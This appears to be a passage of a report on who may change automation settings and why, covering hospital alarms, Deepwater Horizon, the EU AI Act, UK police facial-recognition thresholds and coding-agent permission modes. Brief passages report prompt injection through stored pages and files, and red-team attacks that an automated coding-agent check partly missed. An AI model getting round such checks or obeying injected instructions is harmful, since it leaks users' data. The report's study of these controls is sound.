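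Even in Lockdown Mode, malicious instructions can arrive in a stored page or an uploaded file and distort an answer, and OpenAI warns that data may leak through connected apps. Willison approves of the mode because its restrictions are fixed and do not depend on an AI model's judgment. He also points out that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

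People seem to have trouble deciding how much access to give an assistant. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various imagined situations. Participants often allowed too much and often too little. The researchers then built a model that predicted people's decisions with 85.1% accuracy. The model would spare users many permission prompts but get about one decision in seven wrong.

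Users therefore need a way to correct earlier decisions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. It finds that most of the commercial agents give users continuing control over permissions, but few systems in the research literature let users edit or revoke access they have already granted.

### When more access makes an agent worse

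Wider access to tools can reduce an agent's performance even when nobody attacks it. The agent has to read a description of each tool before it can choose one. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before the agent had read the user's request. If a task needs four of those tools, filtering the list down to ten that include those four raises their share of the list from 7% to 40%.

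The paper also reports that when a language model received 100 documents instead of 10, its accuracy fell by 10 to 16 percentage points and the token cost rose tenfold, although the larger set almost always contained the necessary information. *ComplexMCP* (2026) likewise found that several models completed fewer tasks as the number of irrelevant tools grew.

The effect depends on the model. In the data analysis experiments in *InData* (2025), one small model answered 11.1% of the easy questions correctly with all 100 tools and 42.8% with only the tools each question required. Large models did better with all 100. Overload may therefore become less of a reason to narrow an agent's access as models improve, but a more capable model can still leak any data it can read and send.

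The gain for small models is also larger than a user could expect in practice, because the researchers took each reduced set of tools from a solution they had already verified. A user who sets the scope before the work starts has to guess which tools the agent will need, and the agent may be unable to finish the task if the user leaves out a necessary one.

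## Who may change a setting

In many automated systems, several people can change the settings, and an operator may know little about what the others have done. Staff at three FAA offices were involved in restricting Guam's warning system, but the radar controller on duty during the crash testified that he had not known about the restriction.

### Who changes settings in practice

The table lists six kinds of actor. For each, it gives a typical change and the information the actor usually has and lacks when making it.

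| Actor | Typical change | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A nurse widens an alarm limit for one patient | Knowledge of the case and of every false alarm | Knowledge of the events that the setting filters out |
| Supervisor | A shift leader raises a drone team's alert threshold for the night | An overview of workload and complaints | The details of individual cases |
| Site engineer | A technician changes the default limits on a ward's monitors | The full configuration and the device logs | Knowledge of how staff respond to the alarms |
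| Administrator | An IT manager chooses a coding agent's default mode for a whole company | A list of which settings apply to whom | Knowledge of what each user is working on |
| Vendor | A manufacturer sends out new detection software | Test results, and sometimes data from many customers | Knowledge of local conditions and habits |
| The machine | Adaptive software stops asking about detours when requests pile up | Whatever its sensors and logs measure | Anything its designers did not have it measure |

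Operators are often the first to answer for a bad result, because they were present and could have acted. The NTSB's findings on the Guam and Tempe crashes illustrate how an operator can bear much of the responsibility for an accident that someone else's settings made more likely, although the NTSB does not decide legal liability.

Supervisors are responsible for the changes they order and, at least in principle, for those they allow. Site engineers and administrators act for an organisation, which shares responsibility for their choices. A vendor's responsibility depends largely on its contracts and product law.

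A machine cannot be held responsible for the changes it makes, so people must be. If the drones' software stops prompting the operator about detours once more than five detections are waiting, whoever chose that threshold is responsible for the rule.

Some designs let a machine reduce its own autonomy but not restore it. In the examples Mavridou and colleagues give for their taxonomy, a robot that fails can put itself into a safe mode, but a person has to authorise its restart. Letting a machine reduce its own autonomy is sensible when someone is ready to take over but dangerous otherwise, as in Tempe, where Uber's software left the emergency to a driver who was looking away.

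### Four questions about a change

*Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes what an actor can do in a given situation from what policy permits or obliges it to do. Someone can therefore adjust a robot's autonomy by changing its abilities, permissions or obligations. The paper is about software agents and robots, but the distinction is just as useful for the people who adjust them.

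The settings people are able to change often differ from the ones they are allowed to change. A nurse might be able to switch off an alarm that hospital policy requires to stay on, or might be allowed to widen a limit when only the engineers have the passcode. Passwords and locked menus can prevent forbidden changes only when people make them through the software. They could not have stopped someone from covering the alarm speaker with heavy paper, as happened in the Maryland radar room.

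Permission usually has limits, and a change may or may not leave a trace. That makes four questions to ask about any change:

1. Can this person make the change?
2. Do the rules let this person make it?
3. Does the change stay within the permitted range, including any limits on when it may apply and for how long?
4. Does a record show who changed what, when and why?

Whether a person may change a setting and whether the new value is allowed are separate questions. Suppose a hospital lets nurses lower the limit for a low-oxygen alarm from 90% to as little as 85%. A nurse who sets it to 80% has the right to change the limit but has gone outside the permitted range. A visitor who sets it to 88% has stayed within the range but has no right to change the limit. Both changes are unauthorised, but they need different remedies. The monitor's software could reject any value below 85%, whereas stopping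 the visitor would require a login or a locked screen.

Checking only whether someone had authorised the change at Guam would have missed two problems. The Technical Center was able to make the change, and the regional office had approved it, but it was almost certainly outside the permitted range, given the FAA's guidance to keep excluded areas small. The record was also incomplete, because nobody had documented the reported agreement that the restriction would be temporary.

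### Approved, unauthorised, tolerated and ad hoc changes

A change is approved if someone with authority over the setting has agreed to it, either case by case or through a rule made in advance, and it stays within the limits of that agreement. It is unauthorised if the person making it has no right to, or if it goes outside the permitted range. An unauthorised change is tolerated if the people responsible for enforcing the rule know about it and let it continue.

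An ad hoc change is one that someone improvises outside any planned procedure. It may be approved or unauthorised. For example, if fog rolls in and a supervisor with the authority to change the alert threshold tells a drone operator to lower it, the change is both ad hoc and approved.

These definitions are easy to apply when the rules are clear and people follow them. Four kinds of change are more difficult.

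The first case is a forbidden change that everyone makes. Suppose only doctors may widen alarm limits on a ward, but all the night nurses do it. If the ward manager knows and does nothing, the practice is tolerated but still unauthorised. The hospital could invoke the rule against the nurses after an accident, even if it had never enforced it before. Nobody has stated how far the nurses may go, so a nurse who has seen colleagues set a limit of 85% without trouble cannot tell whether the manager would accept 80%. If the manager has the authority to change the rule and tells the nurses what they may do, the practice becomes approved.

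Whether a change is authorised does not depend on how common it is. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The product offers both options, so these changes are authorised unless an employer or client forbids them.

A permitted change is still authorised if nobody records it, unless the rules make recording a condition of permission. But without a record, it may be impossible to distinguish from an unauthorised change. An engineer who finds the drones' threshold at 0.8 the next morning cannot tell whether an operator chose that value, an update reset it or it had been 0.8 all along.

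An emergency can give someone a good reason to break a rule. Suppose the drone team's rules require a wait of at least thirty seconds before each drop. A dam fails upstream, and the operator cuts the wait to five seconds because people are drifting away. The change is ad hoc and unauthorised even if it saves lives, since "unauthorised" means only that the operator lacked the authority to make it.

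Rules can avoid this result by permitting emergency exceptions in advance. US aviation regulations let the pilot in command depart from the flight rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires, and the pilot must send a written report if the FAA asks for one. Such a departure is ad hoc but authorised. A similar clause for the drone team could let the operator shorten the wait in an emergency and require an explanation afterwards.

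Vendor updates are hard to classify because the operator may never see them. A hospital that accepts automatic updates has formally agreed to whatever the vendor sends, but perhaps nobody there has considered the particular change. It seems reasonable to call an update approved only if someone responsible for the system's use could have learned of it and refused it.

Anthropic's switch to auto mode largely passes this test. The company announced the change a week before it took effect, let users and administrators opt out, and gave large organisations extra time to review it.

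An update can also change what a setting does without changing its name or value. Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the automated check in response, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Users who stayed in auto mode got better protection without changing anything. An update could also make protection worse. Similarly, retrained detection software could give the same pictures lower confidence values, so that a threshold of 0.8 would filter out more people than before.

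### Hospital alarms

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires them to decide who may change alarm settings. Under its *National Performance Goals* (2025), in effect since January 2026, each hospital first identifies its most important alarm signals. The hospital considers the risk to patients if staff miss a signal, past incidents, and whether the signal is needed or just adds noise.

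The hospital must have a written policy for these alarms that covers appropriate settings, when staff may change or disable them, and who has authority to set limits, change them or turn them off. Listing these powers separately lets a hospital allow nurses to adjust a limit but not turn it off. The policy must also cover how staff check that each alarm is set accurately, works properly and can be noticed.

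The 2026 goals mostly reorganise older rules. They replaced the National Patient Safety Goals without adding requirements, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025). The alarm goal began in 2014, when hospitals had to make alarm safety a priority and identify their most important alarms, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Joint Commission 2014 National Patient Safety Goals released*. A second phase followed in 2016.

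Under the requirement, each hospital must decide for itself who may change alarm settings. One hospital could let every nurse widen a limit while another allowed only doctors to do so, and both could comply. Hospitals must document the policy, but the text does not explicitly require a record of each change. Checks on individual alarms could catch an unrecorded change if the checker can find out what the setting should be. The policy does not have to cover alarms that a hospital leaves off its list of important signals.

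### Chemical plants

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a process-safety standard for workplaces with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. It requires a written procedure, called management of change, for any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures other than a like-for-like replacement. Before making the change, the employer has to consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the process restarts.

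An appendix to the OSHA standard gives changes to alarms and to interlocks (devices that block an unsafe action or shut equipment down) as examples of equipment changes. It also recommends time limits for temporary changes because such changes tend to become permanent if nobody monitors them. Guam's "temporary" restriction was the kind of change this advice is meant to prevent, although the OSHA standard did not apply to it.

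A full review makes sense for a lasting change to an alarm, but it is too slow when a faulty sensor keeps setting off an alarm during the night. ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm standard for the process industries, covers both situations. Lasting changes go through management of change, while for short-term problems the plant can let operators "shelve" an alarm, which suppresses it temporarily, with controls to bring it back. This gives operators an approved alternative to improvising. A hospital could do the same with alarm limits by having each nurse's adjustment expire at the end of the shift unless someone renews it.

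### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. For high-risk systems, *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under *Article 14*, those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system.

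The powers listed in Article 14 cover single decisions and whether the system runs at all, but they do not include a right to change a threshold. Whether an overseer may do that depends on the instructions for use and on how the deployer assigns authority among its staff. An overseer could therefore have every listed power and still be unable to correct a bad setting, except by overriding its results one at a time.

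Under activeMind.legal's text of *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's legal obligations if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that remains high-risk. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 3* defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in use that meets two conditions. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, which tests whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and the change affects that compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

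Suppose a provider has assessed face-matching software at thresholds from 0.80 to 0.95. A police force that lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 makes a change the provider planned for. If the force lowers it to 0.60 and false matches rise so much that the software no longer meets the accuracy requirements, the force may have made a substantial modification. Cases in between are less clear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a European regulatory think tank, notes that the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on the subject.

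The Act applies a similar test to systems that continue to learn. According to the European Commission's text of *Recital 128*, automatic changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them. The provider's planning and testing are therefore central to whether a change by a person or the machine is acceptable.

Deployers must keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for settings. At Guam, six months of logs would not have included the original change. A deployer could avoid this by keeping the record of each setting while the setting is in force and for some time afterwards.

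Article 26 also has a procedure for urgent cases, although it covers the use of a system, not its settings. Police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a particular suspect must generally request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to that use. The same approach could work for an emergency change to a setting, with the old value returning automatically if nobody approved the new one in time. But a later refusal cannot undo some results, such as a dropped flotation device.

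The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

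Many robots will come under different rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, explains that AI in machinery is no longer subject to the full high-risk regime. Instead, the Commission must add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the EU's machinery regulation. These include human oversight, but the commentary does not list Article 26 among the articles to be transferred. A factory robot may therefore need a way for people to intervene, but its owner may have no duty under the AI Act to assign someone competent to do so, although workplace safety law may impose a similar duty.

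### Coding agents

Administrators of coding agents can enforce some of their rules through the software. In Claude Code, they can set the default mode in which sessions start across a whole organisation, or remove auto mode as an option by turning it off.

Garner Health, a US healthcare company, used this control to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. According to Anthropic, the company no longer depends on hand-maintained lists of allowed commands. A central default is easier to inspect than hundreds of personal lists, but a bad choice affects everyone at once.

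Administrators can also add "hard deny" rules for actions that auto mode must never approve, even at a user's request. By default, these cover sending code or secrets outside the organisation. A user can still do this by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves, so an organisation that wants to prevent it altogether also needs controls elsewhere, for example on its network.

Making a rule easier to follow can work better than enforcing it. Anthropic reports that engineers at Gusto, a payroll software company, were tiring of permission prompts and moving towards bypassing the checks entirely, so the company adopted auto mode. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included at least one blocked action. This suggests that the check has some effect, although the figure does not show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

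### Robot teams

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes that teams working with robots in dangerous places agree before a mission on a concept of operations, which describes how the team will work. It would define which tasks a robot may do alone, which need supervision or remote control, and under what conditions the automation level changes. It would also state who may have to answer for the robot's actions, including users, commanders, technicians and manufacturers.

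Webb and Hunt argue that a robot that has to choose between watching a target building and helping to evacuate a civilian should pass the decision to a person. The concept of operations might let a slow rover map an empty building by itself but require closer human control of an unreliable drone near civilians. Either a person or the machine could trigger a change of setting, and they consider precise conditions especially important when the machine does so.

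They also want a robot's autonomy to depend partly on how much its teammates trust it, which is harder to write into a rule. Questionnaires would be unwelcome during a rescue, so the robot would have to estimate trust from behaviour. In an experiment with 22 people, each working with two robots, Webb and colleagues found that changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. This is too little evidence to let a machine change its own automation level based on estimated trust. Distance from civilians and loss of the radio link would be better triggers, because the team can measure them directly and check them afterwards.

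Webb and Hunt expect a written concept of operations to increase trust by making robots more predictable and responsibilities clearer, but they do not test this. They acknowledge that a team formed during an emergency, with unfamiliar robots, would have little time to write one, so they suggest standard approaches within fields such as the emergency services. A fire service could, for example, bar every robot it borrows from raising its own automation level near people unless a named crew member agrees.

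## Why settings get changed

People have reasons to change settings even when rules limit who may do so. Experiments, surveys and accident investigations point to six pressures: nuisance alarms, workload, time pressure, convenience and habit, fear of blame, and output targets. These pressures affect managers as well as operators, and people who give in to them are often trying to solve a real problem.

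### Nuisance alarms

A nuisance alarm requires no action from the person who receives it, though it may be accurate. For example, a heart monitor may correctly report a fast pulse when the patient has just climbed out of bed. Frequent nuisance alarms can lead people to ignore real warnings (the "cry wolf" effect), so silencing some of them can be a sincere attempt to improve safety. The FAA restricted Guam's altitude warnings to reduce nuisance alarms, and Uber delayed its software's emergency response for a similar reason.

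On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 of the 126 people on board. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified at joint hearings of the US Coast Guard and the federal offshore regulator that the general alarm, which was meant to warn everyone on board of an emergency, was in "inhibited" mode. The detectors still reported fire or gas to the bridge, but the general alarm would not sound unless somebody there triggered it by hand.

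Williams had noticed the setting about a year earlier and asked about it. He testified he was told that the rig's managers did not want false alarms waking people in the early hours. Transocean, which owned the rig, said publicly that the setting was deliberate and followed accepted maritime practice. The rig had hundreds of detectors, and the company did not want a minor local problem to set off the alarm for the whole rig.

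Transocean's concern was reasonable, since people might well respond slowly to a real alarm after a few false ones at night. But a manual alarm works only if someone on the bridge quickly recognises an emergency, perhaps while many detectors are reporting at once. The bridge crew sounded the general alarm only after the first explosion. BP, which was in charge of the well, estimated in its internal investigation that the first gas alarm came about two minutes before that explosion.

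The Coast Guard's 2011 report listed the bypassing of gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems among the rig's safety failings. The general alarm's setting did not cause the blowout, since the crew had lost control of the well before the detectors found gas. Testimony could establish that the setting removed an automatic warning, but not how many people that warning would have saved. The men who died were working on or near the drill floor. Some were already struggling with the well and knew about the danger without an alarm, but others might have escaped with two minutes' warning.

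### Workload and time pressure

A setting that determines how many cases reach an operator also determines much of their workload. Suppose a police officer searches a database of faces, receives 200 candidates per search and looks at each for five seconds. Each search takes about 17 minutes, but would take less than a minute with a limit of ten candidates. An officer with eight searches to finish before the end of a shift has a strong reason to choose the shorter list, whether or not the right face is likely to be on it.

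Operators who could choose how often a planner prompted them seem to have used the setting to make their work easier, with no clear loss in performance. Changing a setting for this reason is therefore not necessarily bad.

Time pressure can affect even an operator with a single task. An operator facing a deadline has to spend time on each check, even though there may be no error to catch. Most of the evidence for this pressure comes from people's accounts of their own work, as when sleep specialists asked for a higher threshold to save time. An experiment that varied only the deadline would be more convincing.

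### Convenience and habit

Some people change a setting just to get rid of an interruption that lasts a few seconds, as many users of coding agents do when they choose "Always Allow". Approval fatigue makes this more likely. The new setting may stay in place for months.

Habit can then keep the setting in place after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. Williams also testified that he had found a safety system bypassed, one meant to cut power to the driller's cabin if gas entered it. He said a supervisor had told him that it had been like that for five years and that the company's other rigs did the same. This is one man's account of a conversation, but it fits the laboratory findings, in which starting values strongly influenced what people chose later. Leaving a setting alone is also easier than restoring the old one, which takes effort and perhaps a justification to colleagues.

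### Fear of blame

Fear of blame can lead people to raise or lower a setting. A manufacturer is more likely to be sued over a missed heart attack than over a hundred needless alarms, so it has a reason to make its monitors very sensitive. The nurse who has to answer those alarms has a reason to reduce the sensitivity. A manager may worry most about the problem raised in the latest complaint.

Blame also affects what people record. If a hospital punishes nurses for unauthorised changes, a nurse who widens an alarm limit may not mention it at handover. There is less evidence on blame than on nuisance alarms, partly because people seldom admit that they changed a safety setting to protect themselves from blame.

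### Unequal feedback

These pressures are hard to resist because operators usually feel the drawbacks of a cautious setting immediately, while the harm from a lax one is rare, comes late or falls on someone else.

Suppose a cautious setting produces ten false alarms per shift and leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident. A lax setting produces one false alarm per shift but raises the chance of an accident to 1 in 1,000. An operator who switches to the lax setting notices the quiet on the first evening. If they work 200 shifts a year, the probability of a year without an accident is

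- cautious setting: 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 98%
- lax setting: 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%

A year without an accident is therefore almost as likely with the lax setting, even though that setting is ten times as dangerous. Even after five years, 37% of operators who used it would have had no accident. They could easily conclude that the setting was safe and relax it further. An organisation with 500 such operators could detect the danger much more easily, since it could expect about 100 accidents a year instead of ten, but only if it recorded which setting each operator was using.

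Hearing about other people's accidents may not correct the imbalance, since developers who knew of incidents with coding agents were no more cautious than developers who didn't.

Whether operators want more alerts or fewer depends on who bears the burden of false alarms. A nurse has to walk to the bedside for each alarm and so wants fewer. A detective looking for a suspect can dismiss a false match in seconds, but an empty list may end a line of inquiry, so the detective wants more matches. The people in the photographs bear most of the harm from false matches.

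### Output targets and the Police National Database

Output targets encourage people to choose settings that produce more of whatever the organisation counts. They do the most damage when nobody also counts errors. British police faced a less formal version of this pressure, because forces expected face searches to produce leads and the police inspectorate wanted more searches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the inspectorate told forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check images against the available databases before closing any investigation.

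The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and Cognitec's software returns the most similar faces that score above a match threshold. Police run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

In September 2024, police chiefs learned from these tests that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Citing internal documents, the journalists Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective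 tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the NPCC reversed the change the following month, although its documents acknowledged that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias.

Both changes were authorised, and the council that gave in to the complaints had itself ordered the safer setting. A rule that only senior people may change a threshold would have made no difference, because they were under pressure too. The NPCC's lead for the database, quoted by the news site DESIblitz, said the decision "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

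That argument is serious because a missed match can leave a violent offender free, and this harm may also come late and fall on someone else. Whether the argument justified the reversal depends on what the missing results were.

### What the tests found

The National Physical Laboratory tested the software with pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photographs (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and was not in it in 3,914. The false-positive rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one face above the threshold.

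| | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match found | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| False positives, everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Asian people | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Black people | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| White people | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
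| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-positive rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women. This ratio is very rough, because the figure for white women probably comes from a single false match in about 800 searches. But the overall difference between white people and the other two groups was far too large to be due to chance. At 0.70 the ratio was only about five, but far more searches for Black women returned a false match than at 0.80, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to which threshold is fairer.

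At 0.90 the software produced no false positives, but it missed more of the people who were in the database. It found 98% of the Asian people, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but *Summary* reports that at the police's setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

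In the tests, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 removed almost all the false positives and only about two in every hundred correct matches. Forces may have lost a larger share of correct matches, because the volunteers' pictures were mostly clear and a blurred image from a security camera could give a much lower score for the right person. But the real database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, so it contains more people who happen to look alike. The matches lost in the fall from 56% to 14% could therefore be mostly false or include many real ones.

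The NPCC could have checked this by counting how many past searches that had led to a confirmed identification still returned the right person at the higher threshold. Figures from Scotland give reason to doubt that most returned faces are useful. A joint review involving the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found evidence of a positive match or lead in only 81 of 4,006 searches, about 2%, although these included searches of a second database, used in investigations of online child sexual abuse.

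### Whether human review is enough

The Home Office's main defence is that people make all the decisions, not the software. According to *Summary*, a trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and the police must look for other evidence before they act. After the tests, the police reissued their training and guidance.

A low threshold would make sense if reviewers could check matches quickly and reliably, but the National Physical Laboratory tested only the software, so its results don't measure how many false matches reviewers catch. Checking matches is also harder than it sounds, because the software selects the faces most similar to the suspect's.

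Review also doesn't remove the bias unless reviewers do better with the groups for which the software does worse. Suppose reviewers reject 95% of false matches for every group. At a threshold of 0.80, 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database would return 99 false matches, and reviewers would miss about five of them. The same number of searches for white women would return one false match, which reviewers would almost certainly reject. Review would reduce the number of mistakes, but the ratio between the two groups would still be about 100 to one.

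Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also pointed out that wrong matches divert police resources. The APCC, which represents the elected police and crime commissioners who oversee forces, concluded in a statement that the police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

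By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes a later case, in which Thames Valley Police told a man named Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denied racial profiling, saying officers had assessed the images themselves before the arrest. If so, human review failed to prevent it. This appears to be the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026 that POST, the UK Parliament's science office, also links to the technology.

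The police inspectorate examined retrospective facial recognition searches and published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. Some checked too little before acting, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. These findings weaken a defence that depends on officers always reviewing matches properly, though they do not show that review usually fails.

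The share of searches that return a possible match, which forces had complained about, has also risen. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, says the inspectorate reported 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That figure may not be directly comparable with the earlier 56%, and it does not show how many matches were correct.

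### Oversight and the replacement software

People outside the police and the Home Office had little chance to object to the reversal. A government timeline in Parallel Parliament's *Police* shows that ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024 and received the final test report in April 2025. The government published the report that December. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only the week before its statement on the report. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

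Better software could make the threshold easier to choose, because it separates real matches from false ones more clearly. The Cognitec version in the database dates from 2020, and the company has since updated its algorithm several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm from Idemia, which the National Physical Laboratory (2025) also tested. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to start operational testing in early 2026. The inspectorate still found bias in the algorithm in November 2026, which suggests that the police were using the old software at least until the inspection.

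*Summary* says the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Its fairness, too, will therefore depend on the threshold, and forces may again ask for a lower one if they get too few leads. The government announced an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). If forces have to tell the watchdog about threshold changes, it could challenge a reversal like the one in 2024 before innocent people become suspects.

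## Effects on coordination

British police forces soon noticed the higher match threshold because their searches returned far fewer faces. Other changes go unnoticed until a colleague relies on the old setting.

### What a team needs

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) write that people working together need an agreement, often unspoken, to pursue shared goals and to tell each other if they drop out. People must also be able to predict and direct one another and maintain common ground.

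In the drone team over the flooded town, predictability means the operator can look away from a drone because they know it will wait for approval before dropping a flotation device. Directability means they can send the drone elsewhere when a boat approaches. If two operators share the shift, common ground means both know which drones wait for approval, and each knows that the other knows.

Operators can direct a machine by changing its settings, but each change makes the machine less predictable to anyone who doesn't know about it. Klein, Woods and colleagues see a similar problem with machines that adapt themselves. The more a system adjusts to its operator's way of working, the more reluctant the operator may be to adjust to it.

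Announcing every change would help, but it takes time and attention. A shared display doesn't guarantee that people notice a change. At an army exercise that Klein, Woods and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander called one of his staff because he couldn't tell whether that person had seen it.

### How a silent change causes a mistake

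In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2005) describe how teams often lose common ground. One person wrongly believes that a colleague knows something. The colleague doesn't know to ask about it, and the first person takes the lack of questions as confirmation.

A silent change to the drones' automation level could go wrong in the same way:

1. At 2 p.m., the day operator has too many requests to answer. They switch the drones from waiting for approval to dropping a device after thirty seconds unless someone objects.
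2. At 6 p.m., the evening operator takes over. The day operator thinks the new mode is obvious from the screen and doesn't mention it.
3. The evening operator asks nothing about it, so the day operator assumes they have seen it.
4. A drone detects a swimmer close to a rescue boat. The evening operator sees the alert but finishes a radio call first, believing that nothing will happen without their approval.
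5. Thirty seconds later, the drone drops the device in the boat's path.

The evening operator's decision to finish the call would have been fine under the old setting. Afterwards, the operator may not suspect that someone changed the setting, since a faulty drone seems just as likely. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues warn that people often explain away the first signs of such a mismatch, which makes the misunderstanding worse.

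In one real case, an airline dispatcher rerouted a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami around a line of thunderstorms, with the agreement of the captain and the first air traffic control centre. The next centre put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain accepted this, assuming that the centre knew about the storms. The dispatcher, who was responsible for about 30 other aircraft, didn't realise that the centre had reversed the change. The storms trapped the aircraft, and when it ran low on fuel, the crew flew through the bad weather to land.

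Klein, Feltovich and colleagues doubt that having people report back what they have understood would prevent many of these breakdowns, because people tend to do so only when they are already unsure. They have more confidence in explaining the purpose of a request. An evening operator who hears from the day operator, "I turned off approvals because the requests were piling up", has more reason to turn approvals back on once the backlog has gone than one who is told only the new setting.

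### Mode confusion

A mode is a state of the machine that determines what it does by itself and how it responds to its controls. Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about which mode the machine is in. The person may then give a command that has an unexpected effect, or fail to step in when they should.

In February 1990, an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 of the 146 people on board. During the approach, the aircraft had entered "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the automation controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. Pilots normally started an open descent by selecting a lower altitude and then pulling the altitude knob. But if the aircraft was already levelling off at its previous target, selecting a lower altitude was enough, which is probably what happened at Bangalore. The crew discovered the problem about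 ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to build up enough thrust.

Early automated systems changed mode only when someone told them to. Newer ones may also change mode when they reach a target or to prevent something unsafe, so an operator can be wrong about the current mode even though nobody has touched a control. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings wrote about the resulting "automation surprises" in 1997. They found that new cockpit automation had reduced some kinds of failure but introduced others, according to *Safe work practice* (Wahl, Evjemo and Lind, 2023).

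When people change the settings themselves, coordination can fail in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

Operators can forget a change they made to the automation. For example, an operator might take control of a robot to steer it out of a ditch and then forget to hand control back. A reminder, or a setting that expires, would help.

Coordination can fail when a colleague never learns that a setting was changed. The radar controller at Guam testified that he did not know the altitude warnings had been restricted. He needed a handover note or a visible sign on his own screen, since a reminder to the people who had restricted the warnings wouldn't have helped him.

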